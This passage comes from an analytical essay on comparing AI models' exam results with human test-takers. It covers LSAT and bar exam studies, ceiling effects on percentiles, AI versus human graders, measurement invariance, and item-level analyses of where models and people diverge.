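| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 3 | 1 | 98.6% |
| QwQ-32B | 6 | 5 | 5 | 93.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 34 | 38 | 38 | 56.7% |
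| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 36 | 31 | 23 | 63.2% |

The last two are small *distilled* models, about a hundredth the size of DeepSeek-R1 and trained to imitate its reasoning. With the minimal prompt, they got 53–56% of the new questions right. They write out their reasoning in the same format as DeepSeek-R1, but the reasoning is much worse.

The title of Ku's paper refers to the three runs with no errors, one by Kimi K2 Thinking and two by DeepSeek-R1. According to Ku, one error in 77 questions still converts to a scaled score of 180 on this test. So GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-R1 also scored 180 with the minimal prompt, and GPT-5 did so with all three prompts.

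It is partly luck that Kimi K2 Thinking had the clean run. On the older questions it made 29 errors and GPT-5 made 12. If the 77 new questions are like a random draw from a large pool of similar ones, these error rates give the following chances:

| Model | No errors in 77 | At most one error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.988⁷⁷ ≈ 41% | about 78% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.972⁷⁷ ≈ 11% | about 36% |

(The percentages use the unrounded error rates.) GPT-5 was more likely to get a perfect score but did not. Kimi K2 Thinking made one error when Ku shuffled the order of the answer choices, and two in the first of five repeated runs. The safer conclusion is that several models now score at or very near 180, and that the April 2025 test is too short to rank them.

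On the 1,037 older questions, no model's accuracy differed significantly between the three prompts, whereas GPT-4's bar exam accuracy ranged from 71% to 80% in Martínez's reruns. Asking the larger models the same question five times and taking the most common answer raised their accuracy by less than two percentage points. Ku found that they tend to repeat the same wrong answer, so this method can't correct it.

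Turning off the reasoning step, which Ku could do only for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, made a larger difference. On the April 2025 test, GPT-5 went from one error to five and Claude Opus 4 from one to seven. Each model lost only about three points on the older questions, and Claude Opus 4's loss there was almost entirely in logical reasoning. Both models still got more than 90% of the April 2025 questions right without the reasoning step. GPT-4 had got 76% on its test, though that test had a different mix of questions.

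The older questions also provide a check on memorization, because models that had memorized them should score higher on them than on the new test. Kimi K2 Thinking scored 2.8 points lower on the older questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 2.5 points higher, and the other large models' scores differed by no more than about a point. Differences of this size are unsurprising when one question on the new test is worth 1.3 points.

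Ku overstates how rare a 180 is among people, claiming in the introduction that "even the strongest human performers" fall short of it. In LSAC's percentile table, a 180 is at 99.85, so about one test in 670 receives that score, and Ku employed someone who had earned it for the study. Ku also reports that the median score for students admitted to Harvard Law School is 174. These models are therefore level with the best human test-takers on the LSAT and ahead of nearly everyone else, including most people admitted to Harvard Law School.

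### What a ceiling does to a percentile

The *ceiling* of an exam is the top of its scale, above which it can't tell test-takers apart. The percentile of a perfect score depends only on how many people also reach it:

percentile at the ceiling = 100 − percentage of test-takers with the top score

The top score is at the 99.85th percentile on the LSAT and the 91st on GRE Quantitative, while the top AP mark starts at the 85th percentile in Biology and the 52nd in Chinese. A model that made no mistakes on any of these exams would therefore get four very different percentiles, and the differences would not reflect anything about the model.

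When a model gets the maximum score on an exam, its percentile is only a lower limit on its rank. A model that scores 170 on GRE Quantitative has tied or beaten everyone in the table. It might be no better than the typical person in the top 9%, or far better than all of them, and the exam has no harder questions that could show which.

Ceilings also hide progress. GPT-5 made fewer than half as many errors as Kimi K2 Thinking on the older LSAT questions, but both scored 180 on the new test, so their percentiles are the same. A chart of LSAT percentiles over time would rise steeply from GPT-3.5 to the first model with a 180 and then stay flat, even if models were still improving at this kind of reasoning.

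Redwood Research's method of converting GPT-4's percentiles to standard deviations stops working at the same point. On a bell curve, the 99.85th percentile is about 3 standard deviations above the mean, and the text-only GPT-4 was 0.95 standard deviations above it, based on the percentiles reported in 2023. The gain since then is therefore at least 2 standard deviations, and how much larger it is depends on abilities that the LSAT doesn't measure.

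### The US bar exam since GPT-4

In March 2026 the legal AI company Descrybe tested ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro on 200 multiple-choice bar exam questions. Each missed between 13 and 23, according to Descrybe's *AI built for law outperforms ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on legal reasoning* (2026). That is an accuracy of 88.5% to 93.5%, compared with about 76% for GPT-4. The source is a press release for a competing product, so Descrybe had no reason to overstate the three models' scores, and if anything the figures may be low.

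Descrybe scored its test by questions missed, but Martínez's reruns of GPT-4 allow a rough conversion to the MBE scale. In those, each percentage point of accuracy was worth about 1.6 scaled points. Extending the same line upward gives:

| Questions missed | Accuracy | Estimated MBE score | Estimated percentile among first-time takers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 88.5% | about 179 | 98th |
| 13 | 93.5% | about 187 | 99th |

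The percentiles use Martínez's mean and standard deviation for first-time takers, which put GPT-4's multiple-choice score at the 79th percentile. The estimates assume that Descrybe's questions are about as hard as those on an official exam, and they extrapolate the line well beyond the accuracies used to fit it. Still, an error of five scaled points would change either percentile by only a point or two.

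These results cover only half of the exam. If a model scored 180 on the MBE and matched GPT-4's 140 on the written half, its total would be 320, which is the 82nd percentile of first-time takers in Martínez's conversion table. To reach the 90th percentile, it would need about 152 on the written half.

The redesigned bar exam, the NextGen Uniform Bar Exam, takes a day and a half instead of two days, runs entirely on computers and has no stand-alone essays, according to Themis Bar Review's *The NextGen Bar Exam Is Here*. NCBE (2026) lists 50 jurisdictions that plan to start using it between July 2026 and July 2028. No AI developer or research team seems to have published a score on the new exam yet.

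The human baseline for the NextGen exam is also still small. In July 2026, 2,640 people completed it in ten jurisdictions, according to NCBE, and Washington later had to scrap its results (Hill, 2026, *NCBE kicks in $50K to Washington bar examinee reimbursement fund*). That July, 44,472 people took the MBE, with a mean score of 140.7, down from 142.4 a year earlier (TaxProf Blog, *July MBE Scores Fall*). Early NextGen percentiles would describe candidates in a handful of jurisdictions, who may be stronger or weaker than candidates nationally.

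### What a full rank list adds

Some countries publish much more about their candidates than American exam boards do. Chinese provinces release tables of how many people got each score on the gaokao, the national university entrance exam. Candidates for India's engineering entrance exam, the JEE, receive a national rank. With a complete list, anyone who knows a model's score can count the people who scored higher, and doesn't need to assume a bell curve or estimate a standard deviation from one state's pass rate, as Martínez had to.

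A rank list helps most near the top. If a million people take an exam, 10,000 of them are in the top 1%, and a table of whole-number percentiles puts them all in the same row. A rank list separates the 10th person from the 9,000th. It can't show differences in ability beyond the maximum score, though. If 50 people have full marks, a model with full marks ties with all 50.

When an exam's only public marks are the top ones, as with some Indian law exams, a model that scores below them can't be given a percentile. *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025) compares models with the official scores of the highest-scoring candidates, called "toppers", on four multiple-choice exams for law school and the Delhi judiciary. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the toppers' average on every exam. Its lead was 14 points on the postgraduate law entrance exam, 20 on the Delhi Judicial Service exam and 25 on the Higher Judicial Service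 exam. The top marks are enough to rank a model this good, since anyone who beats the topper would have come first.

The top marks alone give little indication of where a weaker model would rank. DeepSeek-R1 scored below the top candidates on the Delhi Judicial Service exam, but it could have come second or five-hundredth. Gemma 3 27B, a much smaller model, was 51 points behind them, but its rank is also unknown without the number of candidates who scored in between.

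The result was different on written papers. Five graders marked answers by Gemini 2.5 Pro and by a human on three papers of the exam for advocates at India's Supreme Court. All five gave the human a higher total, but the gap was 9 marks for one grader and 50 for another.

*XLaw-JP-27B* (2026) describes a small open model for Japanese law that scored 120 of 175 points on the multiple-choice part of Japan's 2025 bar exam, by taking a vote over four runs. The pass mark was 81. Prep schools put the average at 102.1 for all candidates and 110.6 for successful ones. The model beat both averages, but its score can't be converted to a percentile because the distribution of candidates' scores isn't available. A commercial product reportedly scored 169.

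The Japanese exam also has minimum marks for each subject. Four single runs of the model scored between 98 and 113, well above 81, but two would have failed because they scored 18 and 19 out of 50 in constitutional law. A percentile computed from the total would place those two runs near the average candidate, even though they would have failed the exam.

### Models graded among human candidates

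In the studies so far, people and models took the exam at different times, and different graders often marked them. Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues avoided both problems by mixing AI answers with those of people preparing for the Thai bar exam. Their paper, *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), describes a supervised mock exam in which 42 law students and practitioners had three hours to answer three essay questions by hand.

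Eight models answered the same questions without search tools. The team copied the models' answers into the same kind of booklet, numbered every booklet and shuffled them. Three examiners trained by the Thai Bar Council each marked one question for all 50 participants, and nobody told them that some participants were AI models. The examiners had written the questions for the study, so the models can't have seen them in training.

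| Participant | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Total out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 6 | 7 | 7 | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9 | 6 | 5 | 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 2 | 7 | 7 | 16 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Speciale | 2 | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 0 | 7 | 4 | 11 |
| GLM-5 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Minimax M2.5 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4 | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| Mean of the 8 models | 3.0 | 5.3 | 4.9 | 13.1 |
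| Mean of the 42 people | 3.9 | 4.5 | 3.7 | 12.0 |

The best person scored 21, one point more than the two best models. Fifteen of the 42 people (36%) reached the conventional pass mark of 15. Three of the eight models also reached it according to the score table, though the paper's text puts the number at two.

The one-point lead of the models' average means very little, because the scores are so spread out that the standard error of the difference is about 2 points. The average also depends on which models the team picked. Eight models as strong as Claude 4.6 Opus would have averaged 20, and eight like Grok 4.1 Fast would have averaged 8. The best models matter more for finding out when AI reached the level of Thai candidates, and they were near the top of this group.

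Scores varied most on the first question, which required candidates to distinguish the rules on partners' dealings with each other from those on their liability to outsiders. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 9 out of 10, but GPT-5.4 Pro got 2, and three models got 0 or 1. Leading models can score poorly on the kind of essay that bar candidates routinely write, so near-perfect scores on multiple-choice exams do not guarantee good legal essays.

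Andrew Blair-Stanek and fellow law professors at the University of Maryland ran a similar comparison on their own final exams, grading OpenAI's o3 on the same curve as their students, according to TaxProf Blog's *AI Gets Its First Law School A+s (And An A In Tax)* (2025). A letter grade on a curve is a kind of percentile band, with the class as the reference population. In spring 2025, o3 got three A+s, an A, an A-minus, two B+s and a B, according to The Faculty Lounge's *AI Gets Its First Law School A+* (2025). Three semesters earlier, an older model, GPT-4-turbo, would have received grades from D to B+.

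A year later the professors repeated the experiment with GPT-5.5, which got two A+s, five other grades in the A range and a B+. TaxProf Blog's *Is AI's Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?* (2026) and ABA Journal's *Is AI getting better at law school exams?* both report the professors' suggestion that progress might have stalled. The evidence for a plateau is thin, because GPT-5.5's average grade is slightly higher than o3's. It is lower only if we discount o3's two worst grades. The professors are inclined to do so because they blame one on human error and the other on a Supreme Court decision that came after o3's training data ended.

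The apparent plateau could also be partly a ceiling effect, since a model that already earns several A+s can't improve on those grades even if its answers get better. It could still have improved in at least one course, where it earned a B+, and the professors warn that a sample of eight exams is noisy.

A Stanford study compared AI models with law professors instead of students. Sixteen professors wrote answers to 40 questions on contract law, then judged pairs of answers without knowing which came from a colleague and which from an AI model. The AI answers won 75% of nearly 3,000 comparisons (Toohey, 2026, *AI beat law professors in 75% of blind matchups, Stanford finds*). This win rate can be read as an average percentile, meaning that an AI answer beat, on average, about three quarters of the professors' answers to the same question. However, the comparison group was 16 people, and they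 had less at stake than bar candidates do.

### When the grader is also an AI model

Many researchers now have an AI model grade essays because grading by hand is slow. An AI grader gave most of the scores in *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026), the largest of the German comparisons with people. The researchers wrote 15 new legal cases and asked people and models to solve them in the step-by-step style that German law schools teach, in which the writer states a rule, defines its elements, matches each element to the facts and then draws the conclusion. Most of the people were law students, and the rest were trainees, graduates and a few laypeople. They had two hours per case.

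The team randomly assigned each case to one of two conditions. In one, people could use statutes, legal databases and the internet. In the other, they could also use any AI model they liked. GPT-5.4-mini then graded the 220 human solutions and those of 12 models out of 100, with 50 as the pass mark.

| Group | Solutions | Mean score | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 65 | 50.0 | 52% |
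| People with AI | 155 | 65.7 | 88% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15 | 66.6 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15 | 68.3 | 93% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 15 | 69.3 | 93% |

*BenGER* gives averages instead of ranks, but the margin of error on the first row implies a standard deviation of about 15 points for the unaided solutions. If those scores follow a bell curve, an average solution by one of the three best models would be at about the 87th to 90th percentile of unaided human solutions. People who used AI did about as well as the best models alone, so on average they added little to what the AI could do alone.

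Seven legal experts reviewed a sample of 45 solutions, with four reviews for each. They gave the unaided people an average of 50.7 and the people with AI 65.4, almost the same as GPT-5.4-mini. The sample contains only five solutions by the three best models, which averaged about 68. The experts' scores therefore support the overall ordering, but the sample has too few solutions per model to confirm any single model's score. The experts gave the one DeepSeek-V4-Pro solution in the sample 77.6, whereas the AI grader gave that model an average of 56.1 over all 15 cases.

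Human graders disagree with each other, which makes them an unreliable standard for checking an AI grader. For a typical solution, the highest and lowest expert scores were 24 points apart on the 100-point scale. Nagl and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which 23 graders marked the same 15 German law exams. The grades for a single answer spanned an average of more than 6 points on an 18-point scale.

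An AI grader can also be badly wrong. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues had three models take the 2025 qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. Human candidates need a full legal qualification and at least five years of experience. The models took the exam after the official sitting, under the same time limits and with access to a database of laws and past rulings. The official jury and GPT-4o both marked the models' written judgments. GPT-4o used the jury's criteria and the correct legal analysis.

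| Model | Multiple-choice test | Written judgment, official jury | Written judgment, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 74% | 37 of 100 | 88 of 100 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 40% | 30 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 70% | 8 of 100 | 85 of 100 |

The pass mark for the written part was 50, so all three models failed on the jury's scores but would have passed easily on GPT-4o's. For the use of legal provisions, the jury gave every model 0 of 30 points, while GPT-4o gave each 28. According to Karp and colleagues, the jury at first thought the best-written judgment, by GPT-4.1, was sound, but saw on closer reading that the model had invented a problem that wasn't in the case.

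(Claude 4 Sonnet's 40% is misleading. Limits on how fast the team could query the model meant that it answered only 30 of the 50 questions in time, and it got 20 of those right.)

These were not the strongest models even in late 2025, so the result shouldn't be taken as the limit of what current models can do. The paper reports the models' failing marks but not the human candidates' marks, so we can't work out a percentile or tell whether most of the lawyers who sat the exam also failed.

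In Thailand, the human examiners disagreed with one another. All three marked 15 of the answers from the mock exam, and their marks differed widely on three answers to the second question. These answers reached the right conclusion but left out the legal provision that decided the case. One examiner gave them 1, 1 and 2 out of 10, while the other two gave them between 6 and 8. The official grading rules don't cover such answers. When Akarajaradwong and colleagues had 26 AI models grade the same answers, 22 gave marks close to those of the lenient examiners, and none matched the strict one.

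One of the lenient examiners had marked the second question for the whole group. If the strict examiner had marked it instead, any person or model that left out the provision could have lost 4 to 6 points of 30, enough to turn many passes into fails. When one examiner marks everybody, general harshness doesn't distort the comparison because it lowers all scores alike, but a rule that affects only some answers can still distort it.

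### Small local groups and large official tables

The human groups in these comparisons range from 16 people to tens of thousands. The smaller groups usually took the exam in a way more similar to how the models did, while the larger ones give more precise estimates of human performance.

| Human baseline | Size | Same questions as the models? | Same graders as the models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBE, July 2026 | 44,472 people | no | not relevant, multiple choice |
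| Thai mock bar exam | 42 people | yes | yes, and unaware of the AI answers |
| German cases, without AI | 65 solutions | yes | yes, mostly an AI model |
| Stanford professors | 16 people | yes | yes, unaware of which answers were AI |

The uncertainty of a percentile p, as a share between 0 and 1, in a random sample of n people is roughly:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

In the Thai exam, 27 of the 42 people scored below the pass mark of 15, so a score of 15 was at the 64th percentile of the group. The standard error for a group this small is 7 percentile points, so the true figure for all Thai candidates could plausibly be from the 50th to the 79th percentile. With 44,472 people, the standard error would be 0.2 points. Each person in the Thai group accounts for 2.4 percentile points, so one more strong student would have visibly changed the ranks of the best models.

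The formula accounts only for random sampling error. It assumes that the group is a random sample, but volunteers for a mock exam or a research event are not. They may be more motivated than the average candidate, or prepare less because the result doesn't count.

Small groups have one large advantage for essays. The Thai examiners marked both the people's answers and the models', so the models' ranks don't depend on a score conversion like the one that made GPT-4's bar exam essays hard to place. A difference of a quarter of a mark per answer was enough to move GPT-4's essays by 18 percentile points, more than twice the standard error from having only 42 people. For multiple-choice exams, where nobody disputes the marks, the large official table is clearly better.

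Adding participants to the mock exam would reduce the sampling error, but slowly. To cut the standard error in the Thai comparison from 7 percentile points to 2, the researchers would have needed about 570 participants, and their three examiners would have had more than 1,700 essays to mark.

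## Whether equal exam scores mean equal ability

Treating a model's percentile as a rank in ability assumes that its score reflects the same mix of abilities as a person's. A law graduate who scores 158 on the multiple-choice half of the bar exam can probably also follow a client's story and notice when an argument makes no sense, because people who are good at one of these things tend to be good at the others. A model could get the same score and percentile with better recall and worse reasoning than the graduate.

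### Measurement invariance

Test-makers call this assumption *measurement invariance*. A test has it if people of equal ability have the same chance of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, write the condition as:

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

X stands for the answers, ξ for the ability the test is meant to measure, y for a particular level of that ability, g for the group, and F for the distribution of the answers. Once you know someone's ability, learning which group they are in should not change the answers you expect from them.

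Sühr and colleagues argue that nobody should treat a model's score on a human test as a measure of a human trait until someone has shown that the condition holds for models. They apply this criticism to OpenAI's table of GPT-4 exam results. Test-makers select and weight questions using answers from a particular population, so a test can fail when given to a different one. The SAT, for example, was built for older teenagers and would assess young children poorly.

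Requiring invariance is too strict for some purposes. If GPT-4 gets 76% of bar exam questions right, it can answer that kind of question, however it does so. Sühr and colleagues accept that comparing models with people on human tests can be informative about what models can do. Invariance matters when someone uses the score to infer abilities that the exam didn't test directly.

The clearest failures so far of human tests given to AI models come from personality questionnaires. According to *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), earlier researchers found that models tend to agree with both a statement and its opposite. Exam questions have correct answers, so this finding doesn't show that exams fail too.

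The usual check for exams is *differential item functioning* (DIF) analysis, which matches test-takers from two groups on their total scores and compares how often each group gets a particular question right. Comparing only total scores can miss biased questions. *Checking Equity*, a tutorial on DIF analysis, includes simulated data in which two groups have identical distributions of total scores even though some questions are biased against one of them.

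A question with DIF can still be good. On a Czech admission test for medical school, women did better than men of equal overall ability on a question about childhood illnesses. Experts who reviewed it thought this was because women there spend more time with children. The faculty kept the question because doctors need to know about childhood illnesses. DIF indicates only that a question also depends on something other than the ability the rest of the test measures.

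### Chatbots and students on the same questions

In 2026, Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues applied this check to people and chatbots in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*. They used a 22-question high-school chemistry test taken by 931 students and the 40-question quantitative section of a university entrance exam taken by more than 4,800 people. Six chatbots, an older and a newer one from each of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, took each test 20 times. The researchers attached the whole test as a PDF and asked for a list of answers.

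For each question, they fitted this equation:

log-odds of a correct answer = β₀ + β₁R + β₂G + β₃(R × G)

R is the number of other questions that the test-taker got right, and G is 0 for a person and 1 for a chatbot. If β₂ and β₃ are both zero, a chatbot and a person who did equally well on the rest of the test have the same chance of getting this question right. If β₃ isn't zero, the gap between them depends on how well they did on the rest of the test. A difference counted as differential item functioning (DIF) only if it was statistically significant and including it improved the model's fit by a minimum amount.

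Ten of the 22 chemistry questions and ten of the 40 entrance exam questions met this standard. One of the chemistry questions is doubtful because it correlates only weakly with the rest of the test. To check for false alarms, the researchers replaced the chatbots with random samples of people and repeated the analysis 50 times. None of these repeats flagged an entrance exam question.

The chatbots averaged about 76% on the chemistry test and the students about 71%, but the gaps on single questions were much larger:

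| Chemistry question | Students | Chatbots | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 43% | 92% | tracking a solution's concentration over several steps |
| 17 | 48% | 98% | applying conservation of matter to a whole experiment |
| 19 | 37% | 80% | assigning oxidation states |
| 6 | 92% | 48% | interpreting models of particles in solution |
| 14 | 83% | 46% | a long calculation from gas volume to mass |
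| 15 | 78% | 37% | seeing what "under the same conditions" implies |

Two chemistry experts concluded that the chatbots did well on questions that a formal rule can settle, and avoided some wrong answers designed to catch common student misconceptions. The chatbots did worse with diagrams, subtle wording and some long calculations. A chatbot that scored 76% may therefore be worse at reading diagrams than a student with the same score.

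The study tested only six models, though, and 20 runs of the same model are far from equivalent to 20 independent test-takers. It also pooled older chatbots with newer ones that scored much higher, so some of the weaknesses may belong mainly to the older ones. DIF analysis becomes less useful as models improve. Several models now get nearly every LSAT question right, as do people with the same total score, which leaves almost no differences to analyze.

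### When two models have the same total

Many exam boards score candidates using *item response theory*, which takes account of which questions they got right. Brazil's national university entrance exam, the ENEM, uses a version in which the probability of a correct answer is:

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the candidate's ability and b is the question's difficulty. The parameter a measures how sharply the question separates stronger candidates from weaker ones, and c is the chance of guessing correctly. The exam board estimates a, b and c from people's answers. If a candidate misses easy questions but gets some hard ones right, the method gives less credit for the hard ones because those correct answers look like lucky guesses.

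In *Evaluating Large Language Models through Multidimensional Item Response Theory*, Taschetto and Fileto applied this approach to ten models, estimating a separate ability for each of the exam's four areas, and compared the results with those of 665,421 candidates. GPT-4o answered 74.9% of the 179 questions correctly and DeepSeek-R1 answered 75.4%, a difference of one question.

| Area | GPT-4o accuracy | GPT-4o ability | DeepSeek-R1 accuracy | DeepSeek-R1 ability |
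|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 30% | −0.42 | 68% | 1.69 |
| Natural sciences | 80% | 1.79 | 67% | 1.70 |
| Human sciences | 96% | 2.04 | 82% | 1.20 |
| Languages | 93% | 1.83 | 84% | 1.22 |

An ability of 0 is roughly that of the average candidate, and each unit is one standard deviation. If abilities follow a bell curve, GPT-4o was at about the 34th percentile in mathematics and DeepSeek-R1 at about the 95th, even though their total accuracy was about the same.

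*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) also concludes that a single ability often isn't enough to explain a test-taker's answers. But using four abilities still requires the assumption of invariance, because the question parameters still come from people. Llama 4 Scout got 12 of 44 math questions right (27%), while the candidates averaged 34%, yet the method put its ability at 0.80, around the 79th percentile. That could be because of which 12 questions the model got right, but it could also mean that parameters estimated from people fit some models badly.

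### Whether the same questions are hard

If models and people use similar abilities, the same questions should be hard for both. Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025), in *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, tested this with 18 open models on 549 questions from a US national school assessment and 504 reading questions for learners of English. They correlated the share of people who answered each question correctly with the probability each model assigned to the correct answer.

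The correlations were highest on the easiest set of English-learner questions, ranging from 0.32 to 0.56, and were mostly weaker on the school assessment. In part of the fourth-grade history test, some models were significantly more confident in the correct answer on questions that people found harder. Larger models spread probability over the four answer choices more like people did, but size had no clear effect on the correlations. But all 18 models are weak by current standards, and they had to choose a letter without reasoning first.

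*Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) reports that models can preserve much of the order of difficulty found among human test-takers, but how much varies widely between subjects and tests. It also cites a study in which ten models consistently underestimated how hard people found the 1,031 questions of a Brazilian achievement test.

*Examining the Behavior of LLM Architectures* (2024) found that, on ENEM multiple-choice questions, the distance between the models' answers and people's depended mostly on how many people had answered correctly. The models also showed no significant bias toward any socioeconomic group. These results seem to suggest similarity, but they don't show that models and people find the same questions hard, because a model that got everything right would produce the same pattern. It would differ most from people on the questions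 that most people missed.

Invariance can fail even when the test-takers are all models and only the language changes. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compares models' answers in English with their answers to the same questions in other languages. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice benchmark, an average of 32% of questions showed significant differential item functioning (DIF), and the figure for Swahili was 69%.

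### GPT-4's bar exam accuracy by subject

No one can run a differential item functioning (DIF) analysis on GPT-4's bar exam from the published results, because they don't include individual candidates' answers. Katz and colleagues do break down the multiple-choice results by subject, but their human averages come from users of BarNow, NCBE's practice platform, who may differ from the people who sit the real exam.

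| Subject | GPT-4 | Human average | Difference in percentage points | Difference in questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 85% | 65% | +20 | about 6 |
| Contracts | 88% | 70% | +18 | about 5 |
| Real property | 80% | 65% | +15 | about 4 |
| Criminal law and procedure | 81% | 71% | +10 | about 3 |
| Civil procedure | 61% | 59% | +2 | less than 1 |
| Constitutional law | 69% | 72% | −3 | less than 1 |
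| Torts | 65% | 71% | −6 | about 2 |

GPT-4's overall lead of about 8 points comes from four of the seven subjects. Torts, the law of injuries and other civil wrongs, is one of people's best subjects but GPT-4's second worst. Both do worst in civil procedure.

The choice of subjects can therefore change GPT-4's rank. If the exam had left out evidence and contracts, GPT-4 would have averaged 71%, 4 points above the human average for the remaining subjects. If it had left out torts and constitutional law, GPT-4 would have averaged 79%, 13 points above it. In Martínez's prompt experiments, accuracies close to these corresponded to the 64th and 87th percentiles of first-time takers. These are extreme cases, chosen after seeing the results, but the rank of a person who did equally well in every subject would barely have changed.

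Some of the unevenness is probably luck. The exam has about 28 questions per subject, so the standard error of a subject score is around 8 percentage points. Even if GPT-4's true lead were 8 points in every subject, differences as uneven as those in the table would appear roughly one time in ten. The deficit in constitutional law is less than one question, which is too small to show a weakness.

Katz and colleagues also had GPT-4 rank its top three answers, which gives slightly more evidence of a weakness in torts. When its first choice in contracts was wrong, its second was right about 72% of the time. In torts, its second choice was right only about 25% of the time, less than the 33% expected from guessing among the three remaining answers. GPT-4 seems to have misunderstood some torts questions, not just picked the wrong one of two plausible answers. But these percentages come from only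 about ten missed questions in torts and three or four in contracts.

GPT-4's scores on the two halves of the exam, 158 on multiple choice and 140 on the written half, are another rough check on invariance. If the halves have a correlation of 0.7 among people, the same guess as before, first-time takers who score 158 on multiple choice should average about 154 on the written half, and about one in seven of them would score 140 or lower. GPT-4's combination is unusual for a person but far from impossible. The doubts about its essay grades apply here too.

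### Memory, time limits and motivation

Some objections to GPT-4's percentiles concern the conditions of the exam. No More Marking's *What is the right way of assessing AI?* points out that examiners disqualify anyone who saw the exam paper the night before, whatever their score, because a score matters only for what we can infer from it. If GPT-4 had learned the exam questions in training, which OpenAI checked for, its score and percentile would both be too high. The objections about memory, time and motivation mostly don't show that the percentile is wrong, but they weaken what people infer from it.

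People take the bar exam without books or notes. In *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance*, Martínez argues that GPT-4 effectively takes it "open-book", because its parameters hold much of the text it was trained on.

GPT-4's mistakes suggest that its position was only partly like that of someone taking the exam with a textbook open. According to Katz and colleagues, it had trouble working out who gets the assets of an invalid trust, gave a wrong answer about when federal courts can hear a case, and misapplied the Rule Against Perpetuities, a notoriously difficult property rule. Someone with a textbook could have looked up the rules. GPT-4 had to recall them, as the human candidates did, though it had read far more than they had.

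The two practical tasks allow a fairer comparison because they supply the relevant law. Katz and colleagues expected GPT-4 to do worse on these than on the essays, since it would have to set aside the law it had learned in training. It got the same average mark on both. The LSAT requires no legal knowledge either, and GPT-4 still scored well above the median. Memory therefore can't explain all of its exam results, though it probably helped a lot on the multiple-choice half of the bar exam.

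Having a good memory doesn't break any exam rule, so the objection that GPT-4 has one doesn't change its percentile. The objection does matter when comparing GPT-4 with lawyers at work, who can look things up. If people lose marks for forgetting a rule they could find in a minute at work, the exam will overstate the advantage of a model that remembers it.

Bar exam candidates have an average of 1 minute and 48 seconds for each multiple-choice question. Some would do better with more time, while GPT-4 needs much less time than that. Its score is fair under the exam's rules, and speed is an advantage in many jobs. But its rank would probably be lower in an untimed exam, and much legal work allows days instead of minutes, so the percentile is a better guide to how it compares with people on quick answers than on careful work.

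More recent models did worse on the LSAT in Ku's tests without their intermediate reasoning, so they do depend on something like time. The closest equivalent of a time limit would be a cap on how much they can write before answering, and the exams have no rule about that.

The more serious problem with exam conditions is that researchers gave GPT-4 the essay questions one part at a time. This could have raised its score, which makes the percentile weaker evidence of its ability.

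Bar candidates gain little by scoring far above the pass mark, so some who scored below GPT-4 could presumably have outscored it if they had studied more.

According to Martínez's percentiles, about 21% of first-time takers scored between 280, a comfortable pass, and GPT-4's 298. If half of them could have scored above 298 with a stronger incentive, GPT-4 would fall from the 62nd percentile to about the 52nd. The real drop would probably be smaller, because candidates don't know in advance how well they will do. Katz and colleagues note that roughly one in five fails on the first attempt, so most have good reason to aim for a safe margin.

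If people taking the bar exam had little motivation, GPT-4's percentile would be a poor measure of what they could do, but it would still be GPT-4's correct rank among the scores they got. This objection is much weaker for the LSAT, where high scores matter for admission.

### From exam scores to legal work

When Katz's university announced the bar exam paper by Katz and colleagues, it described GPT-4 as "proving" that AI can perform complex legal tasks as well as people or better. The paper is more careful, concluding that language models can meet the standard applied to human lawyers in nearly all US jurisdictions, but that many real tasks require more knowledge and ability than the exam tests. It warns that GPT-4 may invent sources, misread facts or fail to follow ethical rules, and recommends keeping a person involved for the foreseeable future.

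Pablo Arredondo, who co-wrote the paper with Katz and others, took a similar position in an April 2023 interview with Stanford Law School. He said GPT-4 alone wasn't sufficient for professional use by lawyers, but it was the first language model "smart enough" to power professional-grade legal products. Arredondo had a commercial interest in this conclusion, since he had co-founded Casetext, which was selling such a product. Still, the exam results support his claim better than the much stronger claim that GPT-4 could replace a lawyer.

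In March 2023, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor rejected the comparison between GPT-4's exam scores and people's. In AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, they raised the possibility that OpenAI had tested GPT-4 on its training data, but saw a bigger problem in judging language models by exams made for people, which the subtitle calls "meaningless for bots". VentureBeat's *Why exams intended for humans might not be good benchmarks for GPT-4* explains that models often acquire and use knowledge differently from people, so equal scores can lead to wrong conclusions.

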